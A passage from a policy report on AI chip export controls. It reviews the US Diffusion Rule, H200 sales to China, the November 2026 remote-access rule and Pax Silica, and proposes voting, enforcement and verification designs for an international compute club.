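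Under the schedule, an approved company's allowance rose eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. World AI computing capacity grows a little over sixfold in two years, so the company would have kept pace. The national cap stayed flat, so its share of world capacity would have fallen by more than four-fifths over the same period. A middle-tier government that wanted large amounts of computing capacity at home would have had to attract approved companies, most of them probably American, or help its own firms pass the review.

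Small orders were a third route, because any buyer outside the bottom tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Bureau planned to count only licensed chips towards the national cap, so thirty buyers could have imported as many chips in one year as the cap allowed in three. The exemption spared universities and small firms a lot of paperwork, but it relied on each buyer to certify that it had not exceeded the limit.

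### The safety it would have bought

The Bureau's stated aims included American leadership in AI. It also expected staged diffusion to give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread. For this purpose, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The Bureau would presumptively refuse a licence for destinations outside the top tier. Companies based in the top tier could store weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. Nobody needed a licence to let foreigners use a model over a network.

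The control's threshold rose as open models improved. It exempted any model with published weights, and any closed model less capable than the best published one, since a thief would have no reason to steal such a model. The best open models are now about three to seven months behind the closed frontier, so the control would have protected only the closed models still ahead of them.

The rule covered about half of the six duties a compute club might ask for. It protected model weights, limited resale and remote access, and would have given the US government a partial register of who held large numbers of chips and where. It did not require any state to license training runs, evaluate models before release or report incidents, so France, for example, could have left its developers unregulated and stayed in the top tier.

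### Why the rule fell

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the retreat partly to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and 17 were not, so a German company could not have passed its chips to a Polish one without American permission, even though the Union is a single market. The European Commission objected on the day the rule appeared, arguing that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

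The rule meant lost sales for industry and limits on where companies could build. Cloud companies faced the 50, 25 and 7 per cent limits, and a seller who needed an ordinary licence had to show a firm purchase order before knowing whether the buyer's country still had room under its cap. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness.

Exporters were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that on 13 May the Bureau announced it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. The Bureau did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026. For 18 months the tiers stayed in the regulations unenforced, and companies could not be sure which of the rule's clarifications still applied. The Bureau removed the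 control on model weights but kept two parts of the rule: an exception for private firms that develop, produce or store the controlled chips themselves, and the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology.

The main requirements never took effect, so we cannot know from this episode whether states would have given assurances in exchange for doubled caps, or whether the caps would have reduced diversion. Designers can still learn from it about consent. The United States asked more than 100 governments to accept a lower status without negotiating with them first, and the firms that stood to lose sales were mostly American. When a new administration took over, few governments or companies had a stake in keeping the rule.

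### Grading by the size of the purchase

The draft that leaked in March 2026 would have tied the level of control to the size of the purchase, whatever the buyer's country. It never took effect, so there is no record of how buyers would have responded, but the idea has advantages. Size thresholds are easy to publish. Danger rises with the size of a cluster, at least for training, and a small university purchase carries about as little risk in Kenya as in Canada. Governments also don't have to tell a partner that it ranks below another.

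The Diffusion Rule had already used size in this way for small orders. The main difficulty is that buyers can combine small orders. Twelve companies that each bought 1,700 H100s would together have enough for a 20,000-chip training cluster. An agency that grades by size therefore has to find out who owns the buyers and where the chips end up, which requires much the same information as licensing does.

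Size alone also gives governments no incentive to supervise their developers well, because a state that did so would get the same terms as one that didn't. The club would then lose its main means of persuading states to accept duties. Size works better as a trigger for duties within each tier. For example, the club could require a data centre with 20,000 chips to register and accept inspections in any member state, while the state's tier would determine how many such centres suppliers will equip.

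### H200s for China

Club membership is worth something only if the top supplier treats outsiders consistently. The United States has treated China inconsistently since 2025. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau would have refused nearly every licence to export advanced chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026.

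The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same TPP. Tang and Tran cite an estimate of just under one million H200s for Chinese buyers, which therefore comes to nearly 15.8 billion TPP. That is almost twenty times what the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import in three years under its national cap. Even if a government had accepted American conditions in 2025 to double its cap, China, in the bottom tier, would have received about ten times as much.

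There is a case for the sales. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, and the Diffusion Rule also aimed to keep approved companies in the middle tier about a generation behind. The licences carry conditions, such as disclosing prospective remote users. Selling to Chinese firms might also slow their move to domestic chips, although Beijing requires some importers to buy Chinese chips as well. But a single government made the policy change, and it did not require China to regulate its AI developers or accept inspection in return.

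According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for China and other restricted destinations. The number of H200s that reach China therefore still depends on how many licences Washington grants and how many purchases Beijing permits, and either government could stop the trade on its own. A club charter would have to bind its suppliers on sales to rivals, because members will not carry out burdensome duties for chips that a rival can get by paying a fee.

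### Five countries and a remote-access threshold

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule came into force on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. It has two main parts relevant to tiers.

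The first is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau cited the risk of diversion, and US officials had already been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, for suspected diversion. The requirement exempts qualifying buyers and users that are based in the United States or have an American parent, if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own site in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

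The other part applies everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, less than half the Diffusion Rule's limit for a small order. A cluster of that size would need more than a year to reach the European training threshold at the efficiency assumed earlier. The control therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model, including some who only want to run one.

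The Bureau anticipated that developers might split work between sites to stay below the threshold. Its rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system, even if only a digital link connects them. Spreading one training run over several sites requires a connection of this kind, so the rule should cover most attempts to do it. The rule is weaker against separate jobs on separate sites, such as running copies of a finished model, because each site could stay below the threshold.

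A data centre can also come under the rule after it has received its chips, if it starts to provide more than the threshold. Those that already exceeded it have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future exports because these data centres already have their chips. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and on how linked sites are added up. The deadline for comments is 19 January.

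The remote-access control is a better model for a club than the country list. It defines a prohibited use, sets a numerical threshold, and applies to American data centres abroad as well as Malaysian ones. The country list sorts buyers by nationality, and the Bureau published no test that Malaysia or Brazil could meet to get off it. Diversion through these countries may well be a serious problem, but the rule would not oblige the United States to respond if Malaysia tightened its customs controls.

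### Pax Silica: many signatures and few promises

While the Commerce Department was rewriting its restrictions, the State Department was assembling partners. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. In the full text published by Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories agreed to cooperate on supply chains from minerals to frontier models, reduce excessive dependencies and coordinate against unfair trade practices. On AI technology, they promised only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". Singapore's digital ministry described the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

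Membership then grew quickly:

- India signed in February 2026. At the ceremony Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, presented the partnership as a counter to efforts that might hold back technological progress, as News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026) reports.
- Ten more countries signed on 25 June, by Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the same day that it had signed for the European Union.
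- ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August.

Some observers saw Pax Silica as an emerging club. The Carnegie Endowment notes that people in India had described it as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected members to benefit from advanced chips and some relief from export controls. Neither benefit was in the text that governments signed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found the criteria for taking part unclear and the commitments vague.

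On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a second text at a retreat in San Francisco: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten signatories as the State Department announcement quoted in *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026).

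According to that announcement, the San Francisco Declaration identifies two kinds of assets to protect. One is sensitive technology, such as components, software and manufacturing know-how, whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, including ports, power networks and communications. The signatories called for stronger enforcement of their own national policies and proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience. The State Department said the text gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

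The summary contains no duty to license training, test models, protect the public from dangerous models or report incidents. The working group on security and resilience could take up some of this, but its stated concern is the supply chain. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed an AI declaration under Pax Silica that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that signed it and later joined a compute club would have to explain at home why it was now licensing its developers.

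The signatories also don't include all five governments that could together cut off the supply of AI chips. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco, but the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not. Asia Times reports that the Netherlands had attended the first summit without signing and that Taiwan had come as a special guest. Taiwan may not have signed because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization solved the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and a compute club would need a similar arrangement.

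*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, called the ten an "exclusive small circle", but it is hard to identify what its members gain. Singapore is the clearest case. It was a founder of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The Commerce Department announced the new licensing rule the same day, and four days later most companies in Singapore needed a licence for advanced chips. The Netherlands, which had not signed, was not on the rule's list.

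One explanation is that different parts of the US government had different aims. The State Department convened the partners, while the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the export rule. Singapore may still receive most of the chips it wants, because exports there need a licence but are not banned. Even so, its signature did not protect it from a restriction that named only five countries.

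### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Public criterion? | A way up? | Firm benefit? | Safety gained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Two criteria, but no published assessments | A doubled cap, but no route to the top tier | Clear on paper, never enforced | Secure weights, limits on resale and some delay |
| March 2026 draft | Size of purchase | Not applicable to states | None, withdrawn | None, withdrawn |
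| H200 licences for China | Conditions on the sale, not on China's conduct | No | Revocable by either government | Disclosure of remote users |
| November 2026 rule | A list for the five countries; a number for remote access | No published way off the list | Only for US-based companies | Limits on diversion and remote use |
| Pax Silica | No | No published route | An "endeavor" to give access | No specific duty |

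The Diffusion Rule's tiers were the best in principle, though allies resented them most. Under the rule, governments knew how many chips to expect and what companies had to do to get more. Pax Silica attracted 25 signatories by asking for very little, so its size is almost no evidence of how many states would join a club with real duties. The contrast fits the participation condition, since the Diffusion Rule placed burdens on states that had no part in writing it, while Pax Silica's signatories gave up so little that a vague promise was enough to get them to join.

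None of the lists is based on a test that an outsider could apply. Five of the San Francisco ten (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule 22 months earlier. Fourteen of the 19 countries in the rule's top tier, including Canada, France and Germany, were not among the ten. The lists differ partly because the two schemes have different purposes and partly because the president changed. A government in the Gulf could reasonably conclude that its access to chips depends more on its relations with the White House than on how it guards its data centres.

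Funding has been no more certain than access. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it had been appropriated or spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify cargo cryptographically. If it worked, it might help a club track chips, but the project's public listing showed estimated funding of zero.

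Several parts of the Diffusion Rule are worth reusing in a charter. Limits set in total processing performance (TPP) stay meaningful when new chips arrive, company allowances that rise on a schedule keep their value, and an exemption for small orders spares most buyers a licence application. A club should replace the alliance test with criteria that a state can meet through its own laws, and treat the European Union as one destination wherever EU law allows chips to move freely. National quotas should partly reflect population or existing capacity, which the flat cap ignored.

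To make membership firm, the charter also has to limit how quickly a supplier can change the terms. The November rule gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence for their Chinese customers, but buyers in Singapore had four days' notice of the new requirement, with conditional relief for goods already on the way. A supplier could keep the right to stop an individual shipment immediately if it had evidence of diversion. But before imposing a licence requirement on a whole member state, it would have to give 90 days' notice, publish its evidence and state what the member must do to have the requirement lifted.

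## Deciding who votes and how the rules are changed

Only the United States government had a vote on the licensing rule of November 2026. A charter with a 90-day notice period would have given Singapore more time, but members also need a way to change that period and every other rule as chips improve. A compute club has to make four kinds of decision. Consensus causes a different problem in each, so each can have its own voting rule.

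| Decision | Problem under consensus | A rule that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a state | One member keeps out a rival | Second tier: entry unless members vote to stop it. Top tier: a vote by a deadline |
| Changing the control list | One member holds up every update | Two-thirds of members, including three-quarters of the suppliers |
| Approving an export | Customers wait while members deliberate | The supplier decides, and silence from the others counts as consent |
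| Punishing a breach | The accused state blocks the penalty | The accused state has no vote |

### CoCom's veto and why Wassenaar has none

CoCom's members voted on individual exports. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government, which could then ask the other members for an exception. Delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests, and approval had to be unanimous. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), they handled 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected only 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases.

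The low rejection rate understates the effect of the veto. Governments settled some of the hardest cases privately and never submitted them, and other requests were delayed. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with extensions, but 176 of the 1977 requests were counted as pending. The United States missed the deadlines most often, and some foreign businesses suspected it of delaying their sales to help American competitors. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* reports that a US panel later looked for evidence that Washington had used the exceptions process for commercial advantage and found none.

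CoCom's members accepted the veto partly because they agreed on the adversary and, in the early years, depended on American money. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. After the Soviet Union dissolved, CoCom's members agreed to disband, and from January 1994 each government made its own licensing decisions. The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept this principle, so each state alone decides whether to approve a transfer. The Arms Control Association notes that Wassenaar has no named adversary. Russia, once CoCom's main target, is a member, and few governments would let such a varied group veto their firms' sales.

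Leaving each government to decide also has a drawback, because one member can take the sales that another refuses. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications to sell machine tools to Chinese users, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. China still got the machines, and American manufacturers lost the orders. The magazine represents an industry that wanted looser controls, but two rival chip suppliers in a compute club could undercut each other in the same way.

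A club can avoid both problems by letting each supplier license its own exports, with two limits. A refusal by one supplier would bind the others under the no-undercut rule. For very large shipments, such as enough chips for a 20,000-chip cluster, the supplier would notify the other members and wait 18 days. Objections from two other suppliers would stop the sale. If nobody objected in time, the sale would go ahead, so a slow bureaucracy could no longer block an export by doing nothing.

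### Wassenaar's list since 2022

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can't veto one another's exports, but any of them can veto a change to the common control list or the admission of a new member. Russia has used this power to block updates to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) more cautiously cites reports that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* also says that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions, but finds that export control regimes could still make small updates in 2025. That December, Wassenaar members announced revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors from the list.

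The other members cannot easily expel Russia, because Russia would have to vote for its own removal, according to WorldECR (2024), a journal on export controls. The consensus rule has also kept out applicants, such as India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that one participating state has blocked Albania's accession, though the European Commission's report on Albania does not name that state.

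Governments that wanted the blocked controls began to adopt them nationally. Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries with national control lists: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. These lists can differ in wording and coverage, and the European Commission warned that such differences could fragment the single market.

On 6 September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began rewarding countries that adopt export controls matching its own. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) required a licence to send certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other advanced items to any country, and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on the same items. The exception applies item by item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not a particular etching tool gets it only for the computers. The Bureau promised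 to update its table of eligible countries as more adopted the controls, and eleven days later it added Denmark, Finland and Japan for certain items.

The European Union followed a year later. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU's 2025 list, in force from 15 November, included items that EU states supported but that the regimes' members could not agree on unanimously. Britain scheduled similar rules for 16 December, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission updated the list again, adding some advanced computing chips and equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that this update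 also included commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar but that went beyond its agreed decisions.

These controls let willing governments act without Russia's consent. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the think tank CSIS, treats them as an early step towards a new regime. The American exception is useful for a compute club because a state can meet its criterion by changing its own law. But Washington alone judges whether another country's controls are equivalent. *Qualms About Quantum*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes as unsurprising that the first eligible countries were close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan. Coordination was also slow. Although the governments broadly agreed, 14 months passed between the American rule and the EU's 2025 list.

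### When the leading supplier acts alone

A leading supplier that can act alone avoids this delay. The United States adopted its October 2022 chip controls alone, and Japan introduced controls on chipmaking equipment seven months later. If Washington had first sought a change to Wassenaar's list, Russia could have vetoed it. A supplier that acts first still needs partners, however. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States must rally them to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

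The United States also claims jurisdiction over foreign products made with American technology, which keeps suppliers from escaping a control by moving production abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), foreign chip factories must check whether their customers have owners in China or another restricted country. A Taiwanese factory therefore has to follow an American rule on which Taiwan had no vote.

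Washington tried something similar in 1982 to stop a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that its allies would become dependent on Soviet gas and that Moscow could cut them off in a crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982), President Reagan pressed the German and French leaders several times to abandon the project, and when they did not, he extended his existing sanctions in June 1982 to American firms' foreign affiliates and to foreign companies using American patents or licences.

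The European Community (1982) replied on 12 August that the rules were unlawful. It argued that a state may regulate its own territory and nationals, but that goods and technology have no nationality. Some European companies would need American permission to export goods they had made in Europe, even under contracts already in progress. The Community added that Washington could not justify the rules as a response to a national security threat, because it had relied on its foreign policy powers.

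European governments defied the controls, a US diplomat recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Washington lifted them in November, about five months after extending them. CoCom survived the dispute, and its members held high-level meetings in 1983 and 1985 and tightened some of their controls. But the National Academies panel found strong opposition to American re-export rules in every country it visited, and evidence that foreign firms often ignored those rules.

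A chip factory today would probably find it harder to defy Washington than European firms did in 1982. Those firms already had the technology to make the pipeline's turbines, while a chip factory needs a continuing supply of parts, software and servicing, much of it American. This dependence gives the leading supplier more power to enforce a sensible rule quickly, but also to change the terms for members that have kept to them.

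The United Arab Emirates shows how little such a state can rely on its status. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it to a more favourable export group, citing the country's commitment to effective export controls. This allowed government agencies and two Emirati AI companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. But the companies' permission will lapse on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau acts, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access Limited*, 2026). In November the Bureau announced that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule, and that the Commerce Secretary could add more countries to the five that already need licences. The reversals of the past two years give governments reason to take these warnings seriously.

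This kind of uncertainty can violate the participation condition. Suppose a state gains 3 units a year from access to chips and loses 2 by carrying out its duties. If it has a 1 in 3 chance of receiving no chips in a given year but must carry out its duties anyway, its expected gain from access falls to 2, so it expects no net benefit from joining, even though the supplier has promised full access.

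### Four voting rules and a combination

Suppose a club has 12 members, and four of them sell finished chips. Supplier A makes 50 per cent of the club's chips, B and C make 20 per cent each, and D makes 10 per cent. The other eight only buy chips. The members are voting on whether to add a new chip to the control list.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Fewest states that can block | Most supply that could be outvoted |
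|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All 12 members | 1 | None |
| Consensus minus one | 11 members | 2 | 50 per cent (A) |
| Three-quarters majority | 9 members | 4 | 90 per cent (A, B and C) |
| Two-thirds majority | 8 members | 5 | 100 per cent |
| Votes weighted by supply, two-thirds needed | 67 per cent of supply | 1 (A), or B and C together | 30 per cent (D and either B or C) |
| Two-thirds of members, including three of the four suppliers | 8 members | 2 suppliers, or any 5 members | 50 per cent (A) |

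Under a two-thirds majority, the eight buyers could pass the update even if every supplier voted against it. The suppliers would probably ignore the result, and the list would control nothing. A three-quarters majority would require only one supplier to join the buyers. If that supplier were D, firms whose governments had voted no would still hold 90 per cent of the supply.

Weighting votes by supply prevents this, since A needs B or C to pass anything. A and whichever of them joins it can outvote at most D and the remaining supplier, which together hold 30 per cent. But the buyers would have no say in rules they must help enforce, such as the ban on resale. Weights are also hard to calculate for real chips. One processor may need a Dutch machine, a Taiwanese factory and an American design, and any of the three governments could stop its production, however small its country's share of the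 final price.

Under consensus minus one, a single member cannot block an update. If each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting for an unrelated reason, the chance that an update fails is 22 per cent under consensus and about 2 per cent under consensus minus one. Objections are rarely independent, though, and a determined hold-out needs only one ally to block an update.

The combined rule in the last row suits the list best. Buyers have a real vote but cannot impose a control that most suppliers reject, and no single member can formally block an update. The other members could still outvote A, but A's firms could then sell what B, C and D refuse to sell, so A keeps a practical veto under any voting rule. The members could pass the update but delay it until A applies it too, which would spare the other suppliers lost sales and leave A to explain the delay. The case for this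 rule rests on arithmetic, because all five supplier regimes have set their lists by consensus and so provide no experience of how it would work.

Removing items needs a different voting rule from adding them. The National Academies panel thought unanimity was essential for adding items to CoCom's list but harmful for removing them, because members would stop enforcing controls they no longer believed in. It suggested letting some entries expire at the next review unless members agreed to keep them, and holding reviews every two years instead of four. A compute club needs the shorter cycle because, at the current rate of growth, the computing power added worldwide each year rises about fortyfold in four years.

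However, expiry is dangerous when renewal requires consensus. The panel was writing about a group of allies, but in Wassenaar today the same provision could let Russia end a control by refusing to renew it. The club should therefore renew entries by the combined vote. It should also raise its numerical thresholds on a published schedule, unless the same majority votes to stop an increase.

Votes on penalties should be counted differently, with the accused state excluded. A two-thirds majority of the other 11 members is eight votes, so one ally cannot block a penalty. Amendments to the voting rules or notice periods should be harder to pass, perhaps requiring 10 of the 12 members and all four suppliers, because every state joined on those terms.

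### Binding the leading supplier

A supplier with a practical veto can still accept limits on how it uses it. The simplest limit is a notice period, which the United States has granted before. In September 2024 the Bureau gave exporters 60 days before they needed licences to send the newly controlled quantum items to a group of close partners. Buyers may stockpile during the notice period. At 500,000 chips a year, the Emirates would receive about 123,000 in 90 days even without speeding up orders, enough for six large training clusters. The charter should therefore limit deliveries during the notice period to their usual rate.

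Multi-year allocations offer more security. The supplier could publish each member's allocation for the next two years and add another year every January, so that a new government could not immediately cancel deliveries members had planned for. The 270 days that the two Emirati companies received are too short for planning a data centre. But a firm allocation would also protect a member that cheats. The supplier could still stop suspicious shipments, but it could cancel the whole allocation only if the other members found a breach.

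Domestic law can make these promises harder to break, if it is specific. The European Community noted in 1982 that American law already told the president to consider other countries' reactions and try negotiation before imposing such controls. It added that American courts might not be able to review the substance of the rules. The United States lifted the sanctions before any court settled whether they were legal. A useful American statute would include the charter's requirements for notice and published evidence, and let affected companies ask a court to suspend any restriction that violated them. Congress could repeal the statute, but that would take longer than issuing an agency rule. Under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Secretary can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

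Presidents will want an exception for emergencies, and a club that refuses one may lose its main supplier. The exception could expire after 30 days unless the other members vote to extend it. They would review the supplier's evidence, but the supplier would not vote. If they found no good reason for the supplier's restriction, they could lift the no-undercut rule and let another supplier fill the order.

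That remedy would fail if the United States could use its jurisdiction over American technology to stop the replacement sale. Washington would have to give up that power over trade between members with matching controls, as it partly did in 2024 when it let eligible countries re-export certain items to one another. In the 1980s, the National Academies panel proposed a similar exchange, in which countries that applied common controls on sales to the Soviet bloc would trade more freely with each other. The United States could still go back on this commitment, but it needs other governments to control what their own firms make. The Netherlands, for example, could respond by declining to match the next American restriction on chipmaking machines.

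## Checking compliance and moving members down

Limits on the suppliers protect honest members but don't stop anyone from cheating. A member with access to chips may still gain more by breaking the club's rules than by keeping them, depending on how soon the others would find out and what they would then take away.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a member lets barred companies rent its chips and gains g units a year until the club finds out. If the chance of detection is p each year, the breach lasts 1/p years on average and brings in g/p. The club then withdraws a benefit worth e a year for T years. Ignoring discounting (the lower weight people give to later gains and losses), the member complies if

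g/p ≤ eT.

With g = 4, e = 2 and T = 5, the member loses 10 from the penalty. It no longer has a net gain from the breach once p reaches 0.4, because the breach then lasts 2.5 years on average and gains the member 10.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Full access withdrawn for five years | 40 per cent |
| Full access withdrawn for ten years | 20 per cent |
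| Demotion for five years to a tier with 42 per cent of full access | 69 per cent |
| Only an even chance that members impose the penalty | 80 per cent |
| Access loses its value five years after the breach begins | about 60 per cent |

Demotion is a milder penalty than expulsion, so it needs better detection to deter the same breach. Doubt that members will act on a breach weakens deterrence as much as doubt that they will notice it. The last row describes a club that is losing its monopoly on chips. Each year a breach goes unnoticed, the state gains more from it and faces a shorter penalty, because losing the club's chips does little harm once the state can buy them elsewhere.

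A second-tier member has less to lose from expulsion. If it gets 42 per cent of full access, it loses only 4.2 when expelled for five years, so deterring a breach worth 4 a year would require a 95 per cent chance of detection. This is another reason to give such members rented computing and hosted models, which leave them less to gain by cheating and let the supplier watch for misuse directly.

The condition assumes that the gain stops when the club finds the breach. That is roughly true of illegal rentals, but not of a secret training run that gives a state a lasting lead in AI. Suppose the finished model is permanently worth 30 to the state, and the penalty is still 10. If the club finds out after the run has finished, the state gains 20 overall, even if it was certain to be caught. To deter the run, the club would need at least a two-thirds chance of stopping it before it finished. If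 the model were worth 100, the club would need at least a 90 per cent chance.

Annual inspections are unlikely to catch a short training run. If inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation over a year, they have only a 2 per cent chance of catching a run that lasts two weeks, which is about how long 20,000 H100s need to cross the European threshold. The chance is 12 per cent for a three-month run.

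It is hard to judge how long such a lead would last. Open models are only a few months behind the closed frontier, so most leads have been short. But a model that speeds up the development of its successors could extend its owner's lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, treats this possibility as central to the debate over US technology controls. The prospect of losing chips in later years will not deter a government that believes it could extend its lead this way.

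The club needs to prevent this kind of breach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes proactive enforcement, such as licensing, from reactive enforcement, such as fines and seizures, and compares the two to withholding tax from wages and collecting back taxes later. The simplest way to withhold chips is to deliver them in batches. If a member is due 500,000 chips a year, the suppliers could send 125,000 a quarter and release each batch only after checking the previous one. The member could still misuse the chips it has, but no more than one quarter's deliveries would be unchecked at any time.

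### What an inspector can establish today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 tools on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret work may have gone further. Grouped by where the check takes place, they look like this:

| Level | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
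| Data centre | Site inspections, power monitoring | Classifying workloads when the operator may be deceptive | Proof of what a training run involved |
| Chip | Analysis of trade data | A registry, location checks by software | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, remote off-switches |
| Company | Billing and usage records, blocking a customer | Identity checks that work across providers | Attested records of a customer's whole workload |

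A site inspection can confirm that a building exists and that the chips inside match the register. Inspectors can check a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of a member's chips have gone missing, checking 300 serial numbers chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This works only if the register is complete and the inspector chooses the numbers. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so members could feasibly build the register by recording each chip at the factory.

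Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large site, but they do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study gives their rate of false alarms. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Even at that accuracy, inspectors could face mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

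Location checks have made the most progress. The Georgetown research centre CSET assessed five types of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based checks passed (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to trusted servers and back, which limits how far away the chip can be. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET still recommends inspections for following up an alarm.

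Such a system is cheap to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so the check may fail to tell two nearby data centres apart. It also does not show who is using a chip, which is the main objection in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, but a weaker one to using location to detect smuggling, since a chip that responds from the wrong country needs an explanation whoever rents it.

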